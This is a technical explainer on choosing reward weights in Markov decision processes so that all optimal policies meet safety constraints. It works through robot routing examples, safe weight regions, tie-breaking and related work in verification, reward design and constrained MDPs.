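# Choosing reward weights so that optimal policies in a Markov decision process satisfy safety constraints

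## What does it mean for reward weights to make optimal policies safe?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act so as to maximize the total of a numerical signal, the reward. A single quantity rarely describes a task fully. A delivery robot, for example, should reach the door quickly, use little battery and not run into anybody. Designers usually write a separate reward term for each of these goals, multiply each term by a fixed number (its weight) and add the results. This sum, the weighted reward, is the only reward the agent receives.

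Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, note that even experts commonly arrive at a reward function by trial and error. This is tolerable for weighting battery use but problematic for setting a collision penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, explain that a large negative reward for entering a dangerous state will generally keep an optimal agent away from it, but the designer does not learn how much risk remains and cannot specify in the reward how much risk is acceptable.

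The alternative is to set the acceptable risk first and then solve for the weights. Given a model of the environment and a limit on harm, the problem is to find weights that guarantee every agent maximising the weighted reward stays within the limit. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring this of every such agent, not just one.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is the Markov property. Each step has a numerical reward, and a starting distribution gives the probability that an episode begins in each state.

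Geibel and Wysotzki give an example on a 6 × 6 board. Each cell is a state, the actions are the four moves, and with probability 0.21 the agent slides in one of the three directions it did not choose. Eleven cells along two edges are error states, and entering one ends the episode. Two other cells are goals. The reward is 1 for entering a goal and 0 for every other step.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. On this board, a policy that never randomises assigns one of four moves to each of the 23 cells that are neither goals nor error states, so there are 4²³ such policies, about seventy trillion. Together with the transition probabilities, each policy determines how likely every sequence of states and actions is, and therefore the average total reward, which is called the policy's value.

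Most of the literature also discounts: it multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. In symbols, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over everything that chance might do. On the board γ is 0.9, so entering a goal on the fifth move is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. This is the agent's only reason to hurry.

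A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) restates two classical facts about optimal policies. An MDP of the kind above always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. If there are several optimal policies, they all have the same value, which makes ties a problem because an unsafe policy can tie with a safe one.

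With several reward terms, each policy has a value vector, which lists its expected total for each term. The value of the weighted reward is the weighted sum of the entries in this vector, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this identity for one reward and one cost with the same discount factor. Geibel and Wysotzki discount the reward on their board but not the risk, and they warn that learning may then oscillate without converging, since the best policy for the combined criterion may not be a deterministic rule that looks only at the current state. A common discount factor removes this problem, and each policy can then be summarized by its value vector when choosing weights.

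### A limit on harm

A safety constraint needs a cost, a number that measures unsafe behaviour at each step, and a cost limit, the highest expected cost the designer allows. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists a limit on the expected total cost as the most common form of constraint in the field.

Often, though, the designer has in mind the probability that an episode ends in a collision. Geibel and Wysotzki express this probability as an expected total cost. They set the cost to 1 when the agent passes from an error state to a dummy end state, and to 0 everywhere else. This transition happens at most once per episode, so the total cost is 1 if the agent entered an error state and 0 if it did not. The expected total cost is therefore the probability of entering an error state.

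The trick relies on the episode stopping at the first error. If the agent can continue after entering a bad state, the expected number of visits to bad states is at least as large as the probability of visiting one, so a limit on the expected number implies the same limit on the probability. Wachi and colleagues describe this as a conservative approximation, and it can be quite conservative. Suppose a robot scrapes the kerb on 2% of its trips, three times on each of those trips. The probability of a scrape is 0.02 and the expected count is 0.06, so a limit of 0.05 on the count rejects the robot even though it easily meets the same limit on the probability.

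Discounting errs in the other direction, which is worse. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps into the episode counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of a collision. A policy that collides with probability 0.10 at that step therefore has a discounted cost of 0.037 and satisfies a limit of 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds this error for a closely related cost. Over a horizon of T steps, with a probability limit of δ, the true probability can exceed the limit by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), which vanishes as γ approaches 1. A designer who needs the probability limit to hold exactly can tighten the constraint and accept some extra caution.

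Wachi and colleagues count seven common forms of safety constraint, including stricter ones that must hold at every step or with probability one. We can ask which weights make optimal policies safe under any of these forms, because each one divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable. The arithmetic is simplest when the reward and the constraint are both expected totals.

### A robot with four routes

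Suppose a delivery robot makes one decision per episode, choosing which of four routes to drive. This is an MDP with one state and four actions. Discounting has no effect and each trip has at most one collision, so the expected number of collisions equals the probability of a collision. The designer limits this probability to 0.05. One route, a shortcut, has a collision probability of 0.10 and breaks the limit, while the other three meet it.

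The weighted reward of a route is its delivery reward minus λ times its collision probability, where λ is the penalty for a collision.

| Route | Reward | Collision probability | λ = 10 | λ = 25 | λ = 30 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0.10 | 9 | 7.5 | 7 | −10 |
| Main road | 8 | 0.02 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 4 |
| Back lane | 6 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 5.75 | 5.7 | 4 |
| Detour | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

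At λ = 10 the penalty takes one point off the shortcut, which still scores higher than the main road, 9 to 7.8. At λ = 30 the main road scores higher, 7.4 to 7. At λ = 200 even a 2% chance of a collision lowers the main road's score by four points, and the robot takes the detour. So 10 is an unsafe weight, while 30 and 200 are both safe, though they lead the robot to take different routes.

The switch from shortcut to main road happens where the two scores are equal:

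10 − 0.10λ = 8 − 0.02λ, so 0.08λ = 2, so λ = 25.

The shortcut earns 2 more units of reward than the main road but has a collision probability 0.08 higher, so the two routes score equally at λ = 2/0.08 = 25. Each further unit of λ lowers the shortcut's score by 0.10 and the main road's by only 0.02, so for every λ above 25 the robot takes the main road and meets the limit.

Any limit from 0.02 up to just under 0.10 gives the same threshold of 25, because the main road meets every limit in that range and the shortcut meets none. The scale of the weights does not matter either, since doubling the weights on both delivery and collisions doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Shi and Knox note that for linear rewards in general, only the direction of the weight vector matters, so a reward with n terms has n − 1 numbers left to choose. We can therefore keep the robot's weight on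 delivery at 1 and vary only λ.

### Every optimal policy, or only some

At λ = 25, the shortcut scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and the main road scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. Both are optimal, but only the shortcut breaks the limit. This illustrates the second of the two classical facts. Optimal policies have the same weighted total, but they can reach it with different rewards and penalties.

The robot could also randomise, taking the shortcut with probability q and the main road otherwise. Every such policy is optimal at λ = 25, and the collision probability is 0.02 + 0.08q, which stays within the limit as long as q is at most 0.375. So this weight has infinitely many optimal policies, some safe and some not. Randomising does not affect which weights are safe, because a mixture is never riskier than the riskiest policy in it.

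The safe weight region is the set of weights for which every optimal policy satisfies the constraint. For the robot, this is all λ greater than 25. A weight is weakly safe if at least one optimal policy satisfies the constraint. For the robot, the weakly safe weights are all λ of 25 or more.

A single point looks like something a designer could ignore by choosing 26 and moving on. Whether that is good enough depends partly on who breaks the tie. If the designer computes the policy personally, and can add a second pass that selects the least risky of the tied policies, then λ = 25 does no harm and weak safety suffices. More often the designer hands the reward to a learning algorithm. The algorithm may have a tie-breaking rule that nobody chose with safety in mind, or no rule beyond the order in which the code lists the actions. Geibel and Wysotzki do have an explicit rule: of two actions with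 equal weighted scores, take the one with the higher reward. That is a sensible rule for getting performance out of an agent, and at λ = 25 it sends the robot down the shortcut. (Their procedure also measures the risk of the resulting policy, so the violation would come to light. A designer who relied on the weight alone would have no such check.)

A designer is also more likely to choose the boundary weight than it may seem. The standard treatment of a constrained MDP, the problem of maximising one expected total while keeping others within limits, searches for a multiplier λ on the constrained total. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, which is to find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises the maximum, over policies, of reward minus λ times the amount by which the constrained total exceeds its limit. With the robot's numbers, λ is exactly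 25. A designer who used this λ as the penalty weight in the reward would have picked the one weight that is weakly safe but not safe.

Some ties remain whatever the weights. Suppose the reward has terms only for time and battery use, and two streets are equal in both, but one runs past a school gate and breaks the collision limit. Whenever one street is optimal, so is the other, and the weights can therefore guarantee at most weak safety.

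At λ = 26 the main road leads the shortcut by only 7.48 to 7.40, so an algorithm that estimates these values from experience could rank them in the wrong order. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, assume worst-case tie-breaking and require every deterministic policy within a tolerance ε of the optimum to be acceptable. With ε = 0.1, the weight 26 fails this requirement and the weight 30, where the lead is 0.4, passes. The definition of the safe weight region is the case ε = 0.

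### The problem in symbols

The inputs are these:

- an MDP without its reward, meaning states S, actions A, transition probabilities P, a starting distribution μ and a discount factor γ;
- reward terms r₁, …, rₙ;
- a safety constraint, here a cost c and a limit d;
- a set W of allowed weight vectors w = (w₁, …, wₙ).

Write Vᵢ(π) for the expected total of term i under policy π, and C(π) for the expected total cost. Let Opt(w) be the set of policies that maximise w₁V₁(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π). Then

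safe weight region = { w in W : C(π) ≤ d for every π in Opt(w) },

weakly safe weights = { w in W : C(π) ≤ d for at least one π in Opt(w) }.

The output is either one member of the safe weight region or a description of the whole region, such as "λ > 25". If the region is empty, the output should show that. For the robot, r₁ is the delivery reward, r₂ is −1 and c is 1 for a collision, d is 0.05, and W contains the vectors (1, λ) with λ ≥ 0.

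In the robot example, the cost is one of the reward terms with its sign flipped, so λ directly controls the penalty on the quantity that the constraint limits. The definition does not require this. In the school-gate example, the cost is not part of the reward, and the weights influence it only through their effects on time and battery.

The other choice is where the limit applies. The definition above judges a policy by its average over the starting distribution. Geibel and Wysotzki set a stricter requirement on their board, a risk of at most 0.13 from each of the 25 non-error cells. The policy that minimised risk alone met this limit from every cell, with an average value of 0.442. The policy that maximised value alone averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two cells next to the dangerous edges. The average risk over all 25 cells could easily have met the limit despite those two.

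They then searched for a compromise by having the agent maximise ξ times value minus risk, raising the weight ξ from zero in steps until some cell went over the limit. The search ended with ξ = 0.64, which is equivalent to a penalty of λ = 1/0.64, or about 1.56, in the notation of the robot example. This gives one weight and one policy that meets the limit, rather than a region of safe weights, and the two researchers say they cannot guarantee that their method converges in this setting. The experiment also does not establish that other policies with the same weighted score would meet the limit.

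Everything in the list of inputs stays fixed while the weights vary, including the reward terms, the cost and, most importantly, the transition probabilities P. A larger λ changes which route the robot takes, but the shortcut's collision probability is 0.10 at both λ = 10 and λ = 200. Fitting better brakes or making the robot drive more slowly would change P, which is a different problem. (Models that treat some transition probabilities as unknowns are called parametric MDPs.) *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) separates the decision of when to punish the agent from the decision of how much, and choosing weights assumes that the first has already been made.

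### Fields that have posed versions of it

The problem has no settled name. Several research communities have studied close versions of it, which differ mostly in what they solve for and which policies must be safe.

Formal verification, the field that proves properties of systems from a mathematical model, distinguishes precisely between "every" and "some". Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that the standard queries on an MDP concern whether a probability is above a threshold for every policy or for some policy. If the robot's limit is 0.05, some policy meets it, but not every policy does, because the shortcut exists. Neither result depends on λ. The question about weights lies between these two, because it covers only the policies that maximise the reward, and the weights determine which policies those are. Verification researchers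 also solve for unknown numbers in the model. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) studies the search for parameter values that make a limit hold under some or under all ways of resolving the choices, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) states the problem for all strategies, including those that no sensible reward would favour.

Safe reinforcement learning methods normally solve for a policy. They keep the safety limit separate from the reward and use a weight on the cost only to help find the policy. Geibel and Wysotzki come closer than most to solving for the weight, since they search over it explicitly, but their goal is still one good policy.

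Reward design treats the reward itself as the unknown. Shi and Knox also consider a region of acceptable weights that shrinks as requirements are added. Their requirements are a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories (complete courses of events), so weights are acceptable if they rank the pairs as the person does. The best policy under such weights may still exceed a cost limit. Banihashem and colleagues place their requirement on every near-optimal policy, which is also the right condition for safe weights. As in the safe-weights problem, they change only the reward, not the transitions. But their designer can adjust the reward of each action in each state separately, which gives far more freedom than setting three weights, and tries to keep the total adjustment small.

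The closest published version of this problem comes from machine ethics, the study of how to build agents that follow moral or legal norms. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) defines the "ethical embedding" problem for an agent with an individual reward, a negative reward for violating norms and a positive reward for praiseworthy acts. The task is to compute positive weights such that all optimal policies for the weighted sum are "ethical-optimal". The weight on the individual reward is 1, as in the robot example. As in this report, the model is fixed and the condition applies to every optimal policy.

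The two problems differ in what they require of a policy. By that paper's definition, an ethical policy has to do as well as possible on the ethical terms, with no limit such as 0.05, and an ethical-optimal policy is the ethical policy that does best on the individual objective. If the robot's only norm is to avoid collisions, the detour is the only ethical route, and λ = 30 is not a solution because the main road still carries a 2% risk. A weight that solves the ethical version is safe for every collision limit that any policy can meet, but the ethical version rules out weights like 30, which would be acceptable to a designer with a limit of 0.05.

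## What does the set of safe weights look like?

With four routes, a designer can find the safe weights by comparing scores directly. With seventy trillion policies, as on Geibel and Wysotzki's small board, that is hopeless, and the designer needs some structure to work with. It comes from the fact that a policy's value vector V(π) stays the same whatever the weights are. The main road's score, 8 − 0.02λ, is a straight line in λ for this reason, and the score of any policy π,

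w·V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π),

is linear in the weights.

### Which totals can a policy achieve?

The four routes involve a single decision. The following example shows where value vectors come from when there are several decisions. A robot reaches a busy road. It can cross at once, which earns 10 and causes a collision with probability 0.1, or it can wait one step. After each wait, the road is clear with probability 0.5, and if it is clear, the robot crosses without risk and earns 10. The discount factor is 0.9.

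A policy's occupancy measure lists, for each state and action, how often the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with an occurrence t steps from now weighted by γᵗ. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) uses this quantity interchangeably with the policy. For a robot that always waits for a clear road, each wait leads to another with probability 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, so the entry for "wait" is 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1/0.55, or about 1.82. The entry for "cross when clear" is 0.45 × 1.82, or about 0.82. Multiplying each entry by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives any policy's expected totals. For this robot, they are 8.18 for delivery and 0 for collisions. A robot that crosses at once has one nonzero entry, equal to 1, and totals of 10 and 0.1.

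Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries f(s, a) cannot be negative, and the visits to each state s have to balance:

Σₐ f(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ f(s′, a′) P(s′, a′, s),

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. At the busy road, with the robot that waits, this reads 1.82 = 1 + 0.45 × 1.82. These conditions are all linear, so the lists that satisfy them form a polytope, which is the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions.

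*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of this polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Each corner is the unique best point for some reward, and every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure. Conversely, if a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were an average of two others, the policies behind those two would have to take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state it visits, so all three occupancy measures would be the same.

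Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same for long-run average costs, assuming that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. They show that the policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in exactly one state, and that randomising only in that state can reach any point on the edge between them. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step by the busy road ends up about 65% of the way from the totals for waiting to the totals for crossing immediately, rather than halfway, because it tosses again whenever it waits and the road stays busy.

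Two deterministic policies can have the same state-action frequencies and therefore share a corner of the polytope. The polytope can then have fewer corners than there are deterministic policies. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) deals with this complication for problems with a fixed number of steps. Sharing a corner is harmless for safety, since policies with the same state-action frequencies have the same expected cost.

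The value vectors form a polytope too, because they are a linear image of the occupancy measures. Each of its corners comes from a deterministic policy, but not every deterministic policy gives a corner. If we plot the robot's four routes by reward and collision probability, the shortcut, the main road and the detour form a triangle and the back lane falls inside it. (No value of λ makes the back lane optimal.) The optimal score is the highest of the remaining three lines:

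- 10 − 0.10λ for λ up to 25,
- 8 − 0.02λ for λ from 25 to 150,
- 5 for λ above 150.

The optimal score is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the weights, so it is always convex and piecewise linear. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) studies this function for planning problems on layered graphs. In these problems, the function completely determines the polytope, and each corner is the only optimum for some weight vector if weights may be negative. The function can have very many pieces. Yang cites results on shortest paths in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph, even with a fixed number of reward terms.

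### The weights that make one policy optimal

The next step is to fix a policy π and find every weight vector for which π is optimal. This problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward from observed optimal behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal.

Their starting point is that π is optimal from every state exactly when no single change of action improves it. Suppose the reward R depends only on the state, and relabel the actions so that π always takes action a₁. Write Pₐ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, so a₁ is the best choice if it leads to states at least as good as those any other action leads to:

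P_{a₁}V ≥ PₐV for every action a.

The values satisfy V = R + γP_{a₁}V, which gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the Ng and Russell inequality:

(P_{a₁} − Pₐ)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The transition probabilities are known, so R is the only unknown, and it appears linearly.

Oh and Kim extend this to rewards that depend on the action as well. For a weighted reward, their condition becomes one inequality for each state s and action a:

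Σᵢ wᵢ [ Vᵢ(π, s) − rᵢ(s, a) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′) Vᵢ(π, s′) ] ≥ 0,

where Vᵢ(π, s) is the expected total of term i when the agent starts in s, and the inner sum runs over next states s′. The bracket is a number that the designer can compute once for each term. It measures how much of term i the agent loses by taking a for one step and then returning to π.

In the busy-road example, let w₁ be the weight on deliveries and w₂ the penalty for a collision. Always waiting has value 8.18w₁, and crossing at once has value 10w₁ − 0.1w₂. Waiting is therefore optimal when 10w₁ − 0.1w₂ ≤ 8.18w₁, or w₂ ≥ 18.2w₁. There is only one inequality because the robot has a choice in only one state.

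Every such inequality compares a weighted sum with zero, so it still holds if we multiply all the weights by the same positive number or add two weight vectors that both satisfy it. The weights that make π optimal therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with flat sides and its tip at the origin. Oh and Kim draw the space of rewards as a map divided into regions, one for each policy that some reward makes optimal, with flat boundaries between neighbouring regions.

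The inequalities require π to be optimal from every state, while the definition of the safe weight region requires π to be optimal only on average over the starting distribution. These conditions are equivalent if the agent can start in any state. Otherwise, a policy may choose suboptimal actions in states it never reaches and still be optimal on average. The cone for π is then defined by the inequalities w·V(π) ≥ w·V(π′) for every deterministic policy π′. This list of linear inequalities is still finite, but much longer.

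### Building the safe region

For a fixed w, the occupancy measures of the optimal policies form a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or something larger. If the cost and the reward have the same discount factor, the expected cost is linear on this face, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. We can therefore ignore randomised policies, as with the four routes, and w is safe exactly when every deterministic policy that is optimal at w meets the limit.

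To get the safe weight region, then, we take the allowed weights and remove the cone of every deterministic policy that breaks the limit. The weakly safe weights are the union of the cones of the deterministic policies that meet it. Cones include their boundaries, which is why removing the shortcut's cone also removes λ = 25, where the shortcut only ties. For the robot with four routes, the picture is a line (not to scale):

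```
λ    0               25                  150
     |----------------|-------------------|----------------->
         shortcut          main road            detour
          unsafe             safe                safe
```

Two policies tie at 150, but both meet the limit, so that point is safe. If we let both weights vary, each segment becomes a wedge in the plane of w₁ and w₂, and the boundaries between wedges are the lines w₂ = 25w₁ and w₂ = 150w₁.

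The cone of weights that make an outcome optimal can also be very thin. In an example of Yang's, a dispatcher can achieve the totals (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 2), and the weights may be positive or negative. The last point lies on an edge of the square that the other four form, so it is optimal only when w₁ = 0 and w₂ ≥ 0. If (1, 2) were the only unsafe outcome, all weights off that ray would be safe. A designer who picked weights at random would almost never land on the ray, but one who set w₁ to zero because the first term seemed unimportant would land on it unless w₂ was negative.

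### Raising a single penalty

With one penalty λ on the same cost that the limit restricts, the safe region is as simple as the line above suggests. Take two penalties λ < λ′, let π be any optimal policy at λ, and let π′ be any optimal policy at λ′. Write V for the expected reward without the penalty and C for the expected cost. Since each policy is at least as good as the other at its own penalty,

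V(π) − λC(π) ≥ V(π′) − λC(π′),

V(π′) − λ′C(π′) ≥ V(π) − λ′C(π).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves

(λ′ − λ)(C(π) − C(π′)) ≥ 0.

Because λ′ − λ is positive, C(π′) ≤ C(π). Raising the penalty never raises the cost of an optimal policy, so if λ is safe, every larger λ is safe too. Therefore either no value of λ is safe, every value is safe, or the safe values are exactly those strictly above some threshold.

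The slope of the optimal score at λ is minus the collision probability of the optimal route, so it goes from −0.10 to −0.02 to 0 as λ increases. Because the optimal score is convex in λ, its slope never decreases, which means the collision probability never increases. The designer therefore needs to find only the one breakpoint where the collision probability falls within the limit, however many breakpoints there are.

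The argument doesn't depend on the Markov property or the number of policies, so it holds for any model and any set of policies, as long as the agent actually maximises its objective. It also requires the penalty and the limit to apply to the same quantity. If the penalty applies to discounted collisions but the limit applies to the undiscounted probability of a collision, raising λ reduces discounted collisions but may increase that probability.

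With a second limit, a larger penalty λ can also lead the robot to break a limit. Suppose the detour uses 3 units of battery, the other routes use 1, and the robot may use at most 2. With no weight on battery, every λ of 150 or more sends the robot onto the detour, which breaks the battery limit, so the safe values are those between 25 and 150. Adding a penalty of 0.2 per unit of battery raises the upper end to 170, so the designer has to choose the two weights together.

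### Several weights

When several weights vary, the average of two safe weight vectors can be unsafe, so the safe region need not be convex. Suppose the robot can take a northern route that scores w₁, a southern route that scores w₂ or a central route that always scores 1, and only the central route breaks the limit. The robot takes the northern route at (1.8, 0) and the southern route at (0, 1.8), so both weight vectors are safe. At their average, (0.9, 0.9), the northern and southern routes score only 0.9 each, so the robot takes the central route.

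The unsafe weights here are those with w₁ and w₂ both at most 1. Among non-negative weights, these form a square, and the safe weights form the L-shaped region that remains. The safe region can also be disconnected. If the northern, southern and central routes have value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and the central one is again unsafe, then the central route is optimal whenever neither weight is more than 1.5 times the other. The safe weights therefore form two wedges with an unsafe one between them. A designer who starts in one safe wedge and makes small adjustments, keeping only those that stay safe, never reaches the other.

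Averaging two safe weight vectors does work in one common case, when some policy is optimal at both. Every weight vector between them is then safe. The shared policy is optimal at each point in between, and any policy that ties with it there must also tie with it at both ends, where every optimal policy is safe.

Including the constrained cost in the reward also makes the safe set somewhat more regular. The proof for one penalty applies whenever the other weights stay fixed, so each setting of w₁ and w₂ has at most one threshold for the penalty. In the first example, suppose the central route has a collision probability of 0.1 and the others have none. A collision penalty λ then lowers the central route's score to 1 − 0.1λ. Every λ above 1 is safe at (w₁, w₂) = (0.9, 0.9), and every λ above 10 is safe at (0, 0). The safe set is still not convex, because (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.8) need no penalty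 but their average, (0.9, 0.9), does.

### Unknown transition probabilities instead of unknown weights

All of this depended on the value vectors staying fixed while the weights varied. In parameter synthesis for parametric MDPs, the unknowns are transition probabilities, so the value vectors themselves move. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, give a small example. A cloud service admits a request with probability p and can then repair a fault, which succeeds with probability q. A failed repair sends the request back to admission with probability p(1 − q), and otherwise the request is lost. If x is the probability of eventual success from admission and y the probability from the repair stage, then

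x = p·y,

y = q + p(1 − q)·x.

The solution is x = pq/(1 − p² + p²q), a ratio of two polynomials. If the service instead migrates the request to another machine, the ratio is p²(1 − q)/(1 − pq + p²q). A curve separates the values of p and q where repairing is better from those where migrating is better, whereas the boundary between two cones of weights is always flat.

| p = 0.7 | Success if the service repairs | Success if it migrates |
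|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| q = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| q = 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The requirement also has a different form. As in standard verification queries, it must hold for some policy or for every policy, regardless of the reward. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, call these "angelic" and "demonic" satisfaction, respectively. If the service must succeed with probability at least 0.3, both policies meet the requirement at q = 0.4, but only one does at q = 0.2 and at q = 0.6.

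Parameter synthesis is hard even with the simpler form of requirement. In *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2021) look for one setting of the parameters under which every policy keeps the probability of reaching a bad state below a limit. They note that this is as hard as finding a root of a polynomial in many variables. The difficulty comes from products like p·y above, in which both factors are unknown, whereas in w·V(π) only the weights are unknown. Their methods solve a series of easier convex problems instead and check each candidate with a model checker. The methods scaled to models with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters, including a model of satellites avoiding collisions. A setting that passes the check is correct, but the search is local, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

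The methods from 2026 describe whole regions of parameters, but with some loss of exactness. Chi and colleagues sample parameter values, solve the MDP at each one and fit a low-degree polynomial to the results, an approach they tested on 2,997 benchmarks. For the cloud service, the fit −0.323 + 0.912p + 0.352q is within 0.082 of the true best success probability on at least 95% of the parameter range, with 95% confidence. This guarantee suits estimation better than safety, because the remaining 5% could include the setting the designer chooses. Mallik and Žikelić instead prove that a requirement holds over a whole region. They treat the unknown parameters as part of the state, which turns a parametric MDP into an ordinary one, and then search for functions that certify the requirement. Theirs are the first such algorithms for models with general, including continuous, states and actions,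 though so far they have tested a prototype on random walks.

Neither deals with unknown rewards: Mallik and Žikelić's parameters affect only the transitions, and Chi and colleagues state that their reward structure contains no parameters. Bacci, Hansen and Larsen (2019), in *Model Checking Constrained Markov Reward Models with Uncertainties*, do put unknowns in the rewards, but for Markov chains, which have no decisions. Their example models a doctoral student who accumulates stress until submitting a thesis. The unknowns are the stress of writing a conference paper (c) or a journal paper (j), the stress of an acceptance (a) or a rejection (r), and the supervisor's help (h), which reduces stress. The requirement that expected total stress lie between 0 and 10 becomes

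0 ≤ 57a + 575c + 750h + 175j + 168r ≤ 1750/3.

The inequality and a policy's score are both linear in the weights because how often the student writes papers does not depend on how stressful the papers are. An MDP has a formula like this for each policy, and changing the weights can also change which policy the agent follows.

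## When do safe weights exist, and what do they cost in performance?

Raising the collision penalty λ never makes an optimal policy riskier, but the collision probability may level off above the limit, in which case no λ is safe. In a finite MDP with a single limit, this happens only if every policy exceeds the limit. With two limits, there may be no safe weights even when safe policies exist. Where safe weights do exist, the policies they make optimal often earn less reward than another safe policy could.

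### With one limit, a large enough penalty works

Assume that the reward and the cost are expected totals with the same discount factor, and that at least one policy meets the cost limit d. Minimising the cost is an MDP problem with reward −c, so some deterministic policy π₀ has the lowest expected cost. Since no policy has a lower cost, π₀ also meets the limit.

Now take any deterministic policy π that breaks the limit. It costs more than π₀, so it scores below π₀ as soon as

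λ > (V(π) − V(π₀)) / (C(π) − C(π₀)).

There are finitely many deterministic policies, so these ratios have a largest value. For any positive λ above it, no unsafe deterministic policy is optimal, so λ is safe.

For the robot with four routes and a limit of 0.05, π₀ is the detour and the only unsafe route is the shortcut. The ratio is (10 − 5)/(0.10 − 0) = 50, so every λ above 50 is safe. The true threshold is 25, because as λ increases, the main road becomes better than the shortcut before the detour does. The proof shows that a threshold exists, but it need not give a tight bound.

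The proof assumes a finite number of policies, which guarantees a largest ratio. Suppose instead that the robot can set its collision probability to any p between 0 and 1 by choosing its speed, and that it earns √p. At penalty λ its best choice is p = 1/(4λ²), which is always positive. Standing still would meet a limit of 0, but no penalty makes the robot stand still. If the limit is 0.05, any λ of at least 2.24 brings p within it.

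Discounting collisions at the same rate as reward also matters because it shrinks the penalty for late collisions. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the undiscounted collision probability must not exceed 0.05. A policy that collides with probability 0.10 at step 100 violates this limit but has a discounted cost of 0.037, while a safe policy that collides immediately with probability 0.04 has a discounted cost of 0.04. If the unsafe policy also earns more reward, it has the higher penalized return at every λ.

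### Two limits can leave no safe weights

Suppose the robot can drive through the market, where it hits somebody with probability 0.1, or along a gravel track, where it damages its cargo with probability 0.1. Neither route carries the other's risk, and both earn the same reward. The designer limits each probability to 0.05. A robot that chooses between the routes with a fair coin flip meets both limits exactly.

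Let λ₁ be the penalty for a collision and λ₂ the penalty for damaged cargo. These penalties lower the market route's score by 0.1λ₁ and the track's by 0.1λ₂. If λ₁ is smaller, the robot always drives through the market and breaks the collision limit. If λ₂ is smaller, it always takes the track and breaks the cargo limit. If they are equal, the coin flip is optimal, but so is driving through the market every time. Both routes earn the same reward, so changing the weight on the reward makes no difference. The safe weight region is therefore empty, because an unsafe policy is optimal at every weight vector.

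The existence proof fails at its first step when there is more than one cost. That step relies on some deterministic policy having the lowest cost, and so meeting the limit if any policy does. With two costs, the policy that is lowest on one may be high on the other, and perhaps only randomised policies meet both limits. Every weighted reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the safe region is empty whenever no deterministic policy meets all the limits.

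Even when a safe deterministic policy exists, safe weights may not. If we add a towpath with a 0.05 probability of each kind of harm and a reward one unit lower than the other routes, it meets both limits. But its collision and cargo penalties equal the average of those on the market and the track, and it earns less, so one of those two routes always beats it as long as the reward has a positive weight. The towpath is an unsupported policy, meaning that no choice of weights makes it optimal.

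### Solving for the policy directly

A constrained MDP drops the search for weights and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limits. In terms of the occupancy measure f(s, a), the problem is to

maximise Σ f(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ f(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,

where f is non-negative and satisfies the balance conditions of the previous section. Everything here is linear in f, so this is a linear program, a standard problem with fast and reliable solvers. The solution also gives the policy: in state s, take action a with probability f(s, a) divided by the sum of f(s, a′) over all actions a′.

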